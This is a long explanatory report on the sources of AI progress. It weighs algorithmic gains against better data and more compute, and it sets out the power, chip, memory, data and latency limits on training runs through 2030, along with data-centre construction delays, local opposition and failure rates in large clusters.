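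Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) considers these findings only weak evidence against using past algorithmic progress to predict the future, but stronger evidence that limits on algorithmic research would fail without limits on compute. One reason to expect this is that a company with more chips could get further gains from methods it already had.

### Better data

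Neither the residual method nor the retraining experiments with LSTMs separate better algorithms from better training data. Ho and colleagues say they can't tell from their formula whether newer models needed less text because they learned more from it or because the text was better. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web pages and relied on published estimates for the effect of data.

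The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Developers trained early language models on barely filtered web pages. They now remove poor text, choose the mixture of subjects, pay experts to write examples and use existing models to generate more. Their spending suggests this works. Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025, according to Epoch AI.

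Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the effects of data and model development by combining older and newer model designs and training methods with older and newer datasets. The models ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model whose recipe includes most of the improvements made in between. The oldest dataset contained about 9 billion tokens, or pieces of words, from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on the whole web and uses a trained filter to select text likely to improve a model. Changing the dataset mattered more than changing the model design and training method. Patel and Han nevertheless call it naive to conclude that data engineering produced most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 and that work on models was much less important.

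The measured effect of better training data depends on the test. Educational text may help a model answer science questions without making it much better at predicting ordinary web pages. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, while the best new one was ten times as efficient. A factor of three is much smaller than 22,000, but it is larger than the efficiency gain from almost any single innovation they tested.

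Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, an open project for training small chatbots cheaply, provides a worked example. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests one way to divide the 600-fold saving:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

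These factors are guesses that fit the known total, and other combinations would fit equally well. If these guesses were right, an analyst who credited algorithms with every gain that didn't come from hardware would estimate a 100-fold algorithmic gain, even though better learning methods had contributed only fivefold.

Some gains from data also depend on compute that analysts leave out. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Analysts would usually count this as a gain of more than 30-fold, but someone had to train the larger model first. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities without necessarily helping developers reach new ones.

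If data accounts for much of the progress, a shortage of compute might slow progress less than the experiments with LSTMs suggest. Ho thinks improved data explains the recent gains better than scale-dependent methods do, although data improvements could also depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering web text to give only a one-time gain. They think data for post-training has more room to grow, partly because AI systems could help produce it.

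### Compute and methods in 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, and fitted

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term measures progress that all developers share, the developer term measures the advantage of each company's own methods, and the remainder is whatever is particular to one model. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2.

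At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute. The best model in the first part of their data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with a score of 30%, and the best in the last part was GPT-4.5, with 85%. Their formula divides the improvement as follows:

| Source | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Methods particular to the developer | +0.3 |
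| Factors particular to the model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

The components don't add up exactly because of rounding. Compute alone would have produced more than the whole improvement.

Among all 809 models, by contrast, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and factors specific to each model explain nearly half. Two models from the same company could easily differ 40-fold in how efficiently they used compute. Such differences matter a lot between models of similar size, but they are small compared with the growth in frontier training compute, which was about 5,000-fold in the data. Over the same period, shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5, or between three- and fourfold a year, close to the older estimates for pretraining.

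The frontier result depends heavily on an estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI has not published the real figure, so Mertens and colleagues took an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP from a website, LifeArchitect.ai. The −1.3 in the table means that GPT-4.5, relative to Llama 2, fell short of the formula's prediction by as much as a 40-fold cut in compute would cause. Either OpenAI used its compute unusually badly or the estimate is much too high. If the estimate is ten times too high, and the rest of the formula stays the same, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.1.

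Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without any estimates from that website. This left DeepSeek-V3 as the best recent model, and compute still contributed about twice as much as shared progress, 1.5 compared with 0.7. But their main analysis leaves out ten reasoning models because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When they included those models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale. Their conclusion therefore applies best to the period before reasoning models, and the gains since then may owe more to methods.

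Which models a study includes also affects how much credit compute receives. Ho and colleagues included LSTMs in their data, so the growing advantage of Transformers at large scale appears in their results as algorithmic progress. By 2022 nearly all leading language models were Transformers, so the same advantage appears as an effect of compute in the data of Mertens and colleagues. They checked whether extra compute became more valuable between 2022 and 2025, as it would have if new methods whose advantage grows with scale had spread, and found no statistically significant change.

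### Five decades of AI research

Douglas and Verstyuk give compute a much smaller role, with a weight of 0.2 in their formula compared with 0.8 for labour. They count progress on benchmarks as an output of the field, alongside papers and patents. To measure it, they built an index from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset. The index rises when a model sets a new record or researchers add a new benchmark.

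The formula fits the long-run growth of these outputs fairly well, explaining 88% of the variation in papers, 93% in patents and 66 to 79% in the benchmark measures. This fit supports the weights less than it seems to, because output, computing power and labour all grew over the period, and many different pairs of weights can reproduce a rising trend once productivity is free to adjust the level. The weights themselves come from payroll shares and were not tested against the data on AI.

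Douglas and Verstyuk also had no direct count of the computing power used for AI, so they measured computing power in the whole economy and assumed that AI's share of it stayed constant. Nvidia's revenue suggests that the share grew, since it rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. When they tried a faster growth rate for computing power, taken from records of large training runs, the formula matched the benchmark index and most of the other measures better, but it did not match the papers measure better.

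Douglas and Verstyuk and Mertens and colleagues can both be right because their studies measure different outcomes. Mertens and colleagues study why one finished model scores higher than another, given the methods available when developers trained them. Douglas and Verstyuk study how much new work a whole field produces in a year. If a company doubles its computing power and keeps the same staff, the formula from Mertens and colleagues predicts that a model trained with twice the compute will have about 27% higher odds of answering correctly. Douglas and Verstyuk's formula predicts that the researchers will produce only about 15% more new results.

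The inputs also differ. Mertens and colleagues have no term for labour, so their results attribute part of what researchers and engineers achieve to compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company that achieves 60% of its chips' peak speed. When it buys more chips, problems with the connections between them reduce the figure to 40%, and its engineers spend months getting it back to 60%. A statistical study would record a larger training run and no change in methods, although the company would have got less out of its new chips without the engineers' work.

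## Engineering estimates of how far training can be scaled

If extra compute has driven much of the improvement in the best models, the pace of progress depends partly on how much larger training runs can physically get. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year when Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* in 2024. The study examined whether power, chips, data and the speed of communication between chips would allow that growth to last until 2030, provided companies were willing to pay for it.

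For each limit, the researchers estimated the supply in 2030 and the share that one company could devote to a single training run. They then converted that share into FLOP. Their results, as 80% intervals, were:

| Limit | What one run could use by 2030 | Largest possible run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts (GW), over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
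| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (communication delays) | At most about nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The researchers considered all four together and concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, which used 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. They expected power to become the limit first, then chips.

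A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, again found that runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP were feasible by 2030. The largest known run so far, Grok 4's from July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Training compute would have to grow about threefold a year from there to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, which is slower than the fivefold annual growth since 2020.

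Companies can raise the limits on power and chips by paying for more power stations and chip factories, if they start early enough. The limits on data and latency depend on how developers train their models, so raising them may require different training methods.

### Power

Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, shows how power translates into FLOP. Meta trained it for 72 days on 16,000 H100 chips. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 watts including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If the chips achieved 40% of that speed, the run used

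16,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 6.2 million seconds ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but the 2024 study estimated that it would need only about 200 times as much power. By 2030, chips would do four times as much work per watt. Switching to 8-bit numbers would double that, and runs would last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW.

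The study estimated the power supply from the growth of American data centres. Their total capacity was about 40 GW and might reach 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of this and put 80% of it into one run, it could use about 8 GW, a small margin over the required 6 GW. The study projected that a single site would provide only 1 to 5 GW.

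Epoch AI has since raised its estimate of the power needed. In a later forecast with the Electric Power Research Institute, it put the largest runs of 2030 at 4 to 16 GW, and *AI in 2030* gave about 10 GW. One reason is that runs are no longer likely to triple in length. *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months. If a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP had to finish in 72 days, the length of Llama's run, the 2024 calculation would give 17 GW.

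Estimates of supply have risen too. In the forecast with the Electric Power Research Institute, more than 50 GW of American AI capacity was plausible by 2030, compared with 30 GW in the 2024 study. In January 2026, the world's AI chips already needed over 10 GW, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest sites are now close to 1 GW, so on this trend one would reach 5 GW in late 2028.

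Power stations are cheap compared with the chips they supply. In 2024 an H100 cost about $17,000 per kilowatt it drew, while a gas plant cost about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with equipment to capture its carbon emissions. The study calculated that paying for all its own power generation and fuel would add about 20% to a developer's hardware costs. This would rise to 40% by 2030, because the price of computing falls faster than its energy use.

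Developers can pay for new power supplies more easily than they can speed up their construction. In the United States, a new transmission line takes about ten years, and a connection to the grid has recently taken about five. Developers can avoid some of these delays by generating power on site with gas turbines, or with solar panels and batteries. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* judged in 2025 that power was unlikely to limit training before 2028. That judgment is about the total supply, and construction delays can still hold up particular sites.

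### Training across several sites

A company that can't get enough power in one place could spread a training run over several. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10 GW run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power station with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of optical fibre would connect the sites.

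In each training step, a model processes a batch of data, and the training software calculates how to adjust the model's parameters. In the hypothetical run, every site has a copy of the model and processes part of each batch. The sites then exchange their adjustments, combine them and update all the copies in the same way. The method works if the exchange takes much less time than the processing.

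In the example, a model with 72 trillion parameters trains on 2,000 trillion tokens of data in batches of 1.1 billion, which takes about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, each step must take no more than 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows exchanging adjustments across the network to add at most 5% to that, or about a quarter of a second. At 6 petabits per second, the whole exchange takes 0.22 seconds. Most of that time is spent sending the adjustments, since signals in fibre take 5 microseconds per kilometre and a trip round the network takes only 24 milliseconds.

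The network would have 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable but would cost only about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data centres and $150 billion for the servers.

The run would have more than 6 GW of power but use only 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, whereas the 2024 study considered 6 GW enough for 2 × 10²⁹. The example assumes hardware available in 2025, 30% utilisation and a 100-day run, while the study assumed the more efficient chips of 2030, higher utilisation and a run about twice as long. A forecast in gigawatts is therefore a poor guide to compute unless it also gives the length of the run and the type of chip.

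Nobody has publicly demonstrated training on this scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large sites while they can get them. A spread-out network has more points of failure and needs permits from many authorities. Future training methods might also require more communication than long-distance links allow.

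Other methods reduce the need for communication between sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes one called DiLoCo, in which each site makes larger updates between exchanges and the copies of the model drift slightly apart. Even so, the ordinary internet is a poor substitute for dedicated fibre. Epoch AI finds that training over the internet is growing about 20-fold a year but is unlikely this decade to bring together as much compute as the leading companies have.

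### Chips and memory

An AI chip needs logic, which does the arithmetic, and memory, which stores data and supplies it to the logic. Ordinary memory is too slow, so manufacturers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. The Taiwanese company TSMC places the stacks beside the logic on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's version is called CoWoS.

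The 2024 study expected packaging and HBM to limit chip production, because AI chips used only a small part of TSMC's capacity for advanced logic. It projected that production would grow by 30 to 100% a year. A six-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 16 million H100s:

16 million × 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 15.8 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The speed per chip is twice that in the Llama example because the study assumed 8-bit numbers.

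Chip packaging ran short first. In late 2024 and early 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC then expanded its capacity and the shortage eased, but high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became scarce instead, and the same four companies used almost all of the supply in the second half of 2025.

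Each new chip also needs more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the earlier H200. The four companies' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two thirds of the increase. By May 2026, all three HBM manufacturers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027.

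Money helps less with getting HBM than with getting logic chips. In 2024 and 2025, the four companies used only about 11% of the most advanced logic wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut logic chips. They could get more by outbidding makers of phones and computers. They already buy nearly all the HBM, so they have few other buyers to outbid and must wait for new factories. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the machines in them.

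Logic chips could become scarce next, because Nvidia's newest chips use a more advanced manufacturing process, and AI companies will need a larger share of its capacity. Packaging may also remain a problem. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) lists limited capacity among the drawbacks of CoWoS packaging and describes an opportunity for Intel's alternatives.

Despite the memory shortage, the computing power of newly sold chips still grows about 2.5-fold a year, although Epoch AI notes that this is down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant.

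The 2024 study assumed that a single run could use 26% of the world's AI chips, far more than the actual share, which *AI in 2030* put at about 2.5%. At that share, a run with 16 million H100-equivalents would need a world stock of 640 million. The stock was about 15 million in January 2026. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, it will be large enough in early 2030. If the memory shortage reduced growth to twofold, the run would have to wait until mid-2031 unless the company took a larger share of the chips.

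The largest single site is still far from this scale. Epoch AI expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. At the speed and utilisation the study assumes, the site could perform about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, which is 15 times the training compute of Grok 4 but only about 4% of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

### Data

Under the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, a developer uses about 20 tokens for each parameter. Processing one token takes about six operations per parameter, so

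training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

The 2024 study estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text, excluding duplicates, about 30 times as much as the largest known training dataset of the time. Training on all of it once would allow a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens. The supply of text could be as small as 100 trillion tokens or, with private text, as large as 3,000 trillion. Because compute rises with the square of the data, a fivefold error in this estimate changes the largest possible run 25-fold.

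Developers can extend the supply by training on the same text several times or adding images, video and audio. The study estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If each image or second of video is worth 22 tokens of text, they add more than 400 trillion tokens, nearly doubling the stock. The range for data is so wide because the study considered anything from 2 to 290 tokens per image or second plausible, and because it isn't clear how much a model learns about reasoning from video.

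Models can also generate their own training data, known as synthetic data. This works best when checking an answer is easier than finding one. For example, a model can write many versions of a program, and the developer can keep only those that pass a set of tests. The study estimated that generating enough good data could take about as much compute as the training itself, which would double the total compute needed for a model. In that case, data would no longer be a separate limit, because developers could use more chips to produce it.

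The estimate was speculative, and the study's forecast excluded synthetic data. Training too heavily on a model's own output can make later models worse, a problem called model collapse. Checks on such output are also less reliable outside subjects such as mathematics and programming.

By September 2025, reasoning models had strengthened the case for synthetic data. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training process reinforces whatever led to correct answers. A small set of problems can produce a huge amount of training material this way. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 started from tens of millions of tokens of human data and generated trillions.

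*AI in 2030* also warned that public human text could run out before 2027, although Epoch AI's own summary says there is enough until at least that year. The ECI has kept rising at its faster pace since that warning, which suggests that scarce text has not yet slowed the leading companies. Reinforcement learning may also be limited, as some early evidence suggests it mainly strengthens abilities the model already has. If so, developers would still need new human data, or other methods, to teach a model something its original training did not cover.

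### Latency

Every training run takes a minimum amount of time, however many chips the developer owns. Each step depends on the result of the previous one. Within a step, data must pass through the model's layers in order, first forwards and then backwards, and the chips that share the work of a layer must exchange results before the next layer can start. Adding chips lets a developer process larger batches, but above a certain size, called the critical batch size, larger batches do little to reduce the number of steps.

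The 2024 study calculated the delay for a group of eight Nvidia chips. Each layer requires four large matrix multiplications in each direction, or eight in total. Each multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, plus 9.2 microseconds to exchange the results, so a layer adds at least 110 microseconds to each step; the study used a figure of 120 microseconds.

The study's figures imply that a model with 700 trillion parameters, trained on 14 quadrillion tokens in batches of 60 million, would have about 850 layers.

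number of steps = 14 quadrillion / 60 million ≈ 233 million

minimum time = 120 microseconds × 850 layers × 233 million steps ≈ 24 million seconds

The study treated about nine months as the longest practical training run. Training the model for that long would use about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. In practice, training it would take far more than eight chips per layer, and signals between servers are slower. With a delay of 400 microseconds per layer, the largest possible run falls to about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, still 35 times the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP forecast for 2030.

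Buying more chips of the same kind does not raise this limit, but changing the training method or the hardware can. In the study's equations, the largest possible run grows with the batch size to the power of 1.5, so batches four times as large allow a run eight times as large. In its work on decentralized training, Epoch AI used research from 2025 to estimate a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a very large dataset, about 18 times the earlier figure. This would allow a run nearly 80 times as large. The estimate is a long extrapolation, since DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens.

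Nvidia's newer servers connect 72 chips instead of eight, so more of the data exchange between chips can take place within a server. Models with fewer layers would also train faster. Researchers have removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little loss of performance, but it isn't clear that a model trained without those layers from the start would learn as well.

### The shift towards reinforcement learning and inference

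In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into generating attempts at problems, which is the same kind of work as running a model for customers. Different sites can generate attempts independently and exchange data less often than in ordinary training. *AI in 2030* therefore predicted that reinforcement learning would make it easier to spread training over several sites. Reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to define. An estimate that leaves out the generated attempts could show a slowdown while total spending on training was still growing.

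The growth of inference could take chips away from training. *AI in 2030* considered this unlikely because training compute and inference compute can partly replace each other. A better-trained model needs less inference compute to give an equally good answer. In the report's example, a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training cuts the inference needed to a tenth, the company can get the same results with 10 units of each, or 20 in total instead of 101. A company that wants to use its chips efficiently should therefore keep training and inference at a similar scale.

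The argument holds only while the company can make that exchange and plan its compute over the whole life of a model. When compute is short, a large training run costs the company revenue immediately, while the savings from a better model come later. Epoch AI raised the possibility of such a shortage in May 2026. New chips need the same scarce memory whether they are for training or running models.

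## What happens when large data centres are built and run

In 2024 xAI, now called SpaceXAI, built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* describes how the company moved into a vacant Electrolux factory and often had power before the grid was scheduled to supply it. The company then doubled the site to about 200,000 chips in another 92 days. Installing chips is quick once a building has power and cooling. Nvidia, which made the chips, said that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

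Sites that draw a gigawatt take much longer, about 2.1 years from the start of construction, according to Epoch AI. A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years. The 1-year figure was SpaceXAI's own projection for its next site, Colossus 2.

Epoch AI dates the start of construction from satellite images or permits. It assumes that a building begins operating 150 days after workers finish the roof, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing. It often estimates the site's power from the size of the cooling equipment. The true cooling capacity could be twice or half the estimate, although the method was almost exactly right in the two cases that Epoch AI could check.

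Colossus 2 had the largest computing capacity of any known AI data centre in November 2026, equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips. The record two years earlier was about 100,000, at the first Colossus. Amazon's New Carlisle campus is the largest site by power capacity, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computing equipment compared with 946 MW at Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. New Carlisle has less computing capacity than Colossus 2 because its chips do less work per watt.

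In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027:

| Site | Date | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | November 2026 (running) | 1.5 million |
| Goodnight, for Google DeepMind | October 2027 (expected) | 2.0 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | November 2027 (expected) | 3.5 million |
| Meta Hyperion | January 2028 (expected) | 3.7 million |

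The record for a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. Reaching 3.7 million by January 2028 would require growth of only about 2.2-fold a year and would leave the record roughly 30% below the trend line. Epoch AI describes this as a return to trend and warns that new sites are more likely to open late than early.

### The lead-time argument

In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that lead times would soon slow the growth of computing power. The larger a company's investment in compute, the longer it takes to get what it needs:

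| What the company needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

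A developer can rent a few hundred chips within days. It has to order tens of thousands, and Meta needed six months to add 10,000 in one expansion. Hundreds of thousands often need a new building, and a million or more may need a new power station. A company investing $300 billion would want tens or hundreds of millions of chips, more than existing factories could make. Lead times therefore rise by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in investment.

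Epoch AI expected investors to fund one expansion at a time. If they do, longer lead times also delay each decision to expand further, because they can't see what an expansion earns until it is running and its models are on sale.

The calculation starts from OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute. Its compute spending had grown 2.2-fold in a year, from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. At that rate, a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, the date moves to about 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5-fold a year.

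Much of this five-year delay depends on investors waiting for results from one data centre before funding the next. If a company instead plans a larger data centre every year without waiting, and its plans grow 2.2-fold a year, they grow tenfold in 2.9 years. With the extra year of lead time, the computing power it receives takes 3.9 years to grow tenfold, or 1.8-fold a year, and the trillion-dollar cluster arrives about two years late.

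Epoch AI raised several objections itself. Better benchmarks might let investors predict returns without waiting for sales. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and governments could speed up construction. Colossus took four months to build, when a project of its size typically takes two years. Epoch AI still expected a slowdown, but thought lead times might rise by as little as four months for each tenfold increase.

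### What companies had built by late 2026

Gigawatt sites take about two years, so lead times have so far been close to Epoch AI's estimates. But spending has not slowed. OpenAI budgeted about $50 billion for compute in 2026, nearly four times its mid-2025 rate, while Epoch AI had considered 2.2-fold annual growth unsustainable. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceXAI didn't wait for results either, and were all building very large sites in 2025 before any of those sites had reached a gigawatt.

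The argument may still prove right later, because most of the predicted delay comes at higher levels of investment, where companies would need new chip factories. The memory shortage already fits this pattern. Epoch AI also said in 2025 that training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years if developers gave training a larger share of their chips.

Individual sites have missed their expected dates by months. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five sites to reach 1 GW of total power between January and July 2026. It expected Colossus 2 to reach that level in February, but in April the site still had only 560,000 H100-equivalents, well under half the capacity forecast in November. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin opened its first phase close to the expected date, but Epoch AI has moved its estimate for the site's completion from September 2027 to the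 second quarter of 2028.

By contrast, the forecast for Meta's Hyperion has moved earlier. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the site to exceed 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects about 1.6 GW there in 2028.

### Why projects were late

Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, which will serve OpenAI, ran into repeated obstacles. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) used public filings to trace its history in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The developers planned two gas-fired power plants, each emitting just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State officials calculated that one plant could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. They received about 7,155 public comments and ordered a hearing.

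Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April 2026 and applied to use fuel cells instead, but these also run on gas, and the site has no pipeline. The state refused to let one cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the site to get its first power in 2029. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) reports that Oracle has since issued a force majeure notice, which protects a company financially when events outside its control delay a project. According to 정, Oracle says its schedule has not changed.

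Slow grid connections and shortages of electrical equipment and skilled workers also delay data centres. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that grid connections take seven to ten years in several American metropolitan areas. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold their main lines of electrical equipment three to four years ahead, and one small part for large transformers takes three to five years to arrive. Large companies avoid some of these problems by ordering equipment before construction, generating power on site and using prefabricated parts.

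Inexperienced developers find this harder. The developer of a New Jersey data centre for the cloud company Nebius planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months. Suppliers were late, and installing the power and cooling equipment took far longer than putting up the building. SemiAnalysis estimates that the work took 10 or 11 months, which is still fast for the industry. First-time developers are building almost half of the capacity planned in the United States, according to The Week, and they are also the most exposed when lenders become cautious.

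### Local opposition

Korolov (2026), in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*, reports that New York imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres in July, the first by a state, and that 127 other American jurisdictions have similar bans. In one survey, 71% of Americans opposed data centre construction in their area, up from 42% a year earlier. Their main concern is the cost of energy.

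Counts of the affected projects differ widely because they include different things. Korolov reports that Data Center Watch found at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. STL Partners estimates that public opposition has disrupted about $77 billion of investment in the United States and $42 billion in Europe, according to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (2026). By October, developers had delayed, withdrawn or failed to win approval for at least 47 large American projects, according to a count 정 cites from the Financial Times.

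The company Relae, which counts only data centre cancellations that followed local opposition, found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments formally rejected seven projects and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

Those 16 projects were worth an estimated $64 billion. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a gigawatt of server power costs $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At that cost, the cancelled projects would have provided about 1.5 GW if their stated value includes the hardware, or about 4.6 GW if it doesn't.

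Developers often move a rejected project elsewhere, so not all of this capacity is lost. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that opposition mostly stopped early proposals with no equipment on order, and that moratoriums mostly covered places where few companies planned to build. In Maine, where the governor vetoed a statewide ban, developers had planned less than 5 MW. Their assessment dates from June, before New York's moratorium.

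### Claims that half of new capacity is late

Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, counted 140 American projects planned for 2026, with a combined capacity of 16 GW, and expected 30 to 50% of them to slip to 2027 or later, compared with 26% the year before (E&E News, *Data center construction delays grow*). The energy intelligence firm Currence published almost the same figures in July (Patrizio, 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*), so the two estimates may not be independent.

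Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that SynMax, which sells satellite analysis, judged about 40% of AI data centre sites to be at risk of delay, and that the companies involved denied it. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) gives a similar estimate, from research funded by Marex, a financial firm active in commodity markets. The Oxford article also suggests that much of the announced capacity was inflated from the start.

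Currence's figures don't fit its conclusion. It found that only 5 of the 16 GW were under construction and that building typically takes 12 to 18 months. The other 11 GW therefore had almost no chance in July of opening by December, so nearly 70% would be late. Either Currence missed sites where work was under way, or many of the announced projects never had a realistic opening date.

Knuhtsen and colleagues think both are true of such estimates. They say the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction, and that many announcements come from newcomers without permits, customers or equipment. Over six months, their site-by-site forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites that other developers build for tenants. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast,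 so it has an interest in defending it, and a stable forecast doesn't prove that the sites will open on time. But the forecast is built up from individual sites, whereas the higher estimates of delay depend heavily on announcements.

Even careful observers can disagree about when a site will be ready. The developer of an OpenAI site in Shackelford County, Texas, promised the first building in the second half of 2026. Epoch AI expected the site to have about 310,000 H100-equivalents in January 2027. SynMax used images taken in April to estimate a date of December 2027 at the earliest if work continued at an average pace, according to the Vietnamese site index.vn.

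### How often large clusters fail

Once a data centre opens, its operators have to keep thousands of chips working together. Because the chips in a training run wait for each other at every step, one broken chip or cable can stop the whole run.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 chips at Meta. Meta had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or changes to the run. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the unexpected interruptions, and chip problems alone caused 58.7%.

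One interruption every 3.1 hours on 16,384 chips equals one for every 51,000 hours of chip time. At the same rate, larger clusters would fail this often:

100,000 chips: 51,000 / 100,000 ≈ 0.5 hours, or every 30 minutes

1 million chips: 51,000 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.05 hours, or every 3 minutes

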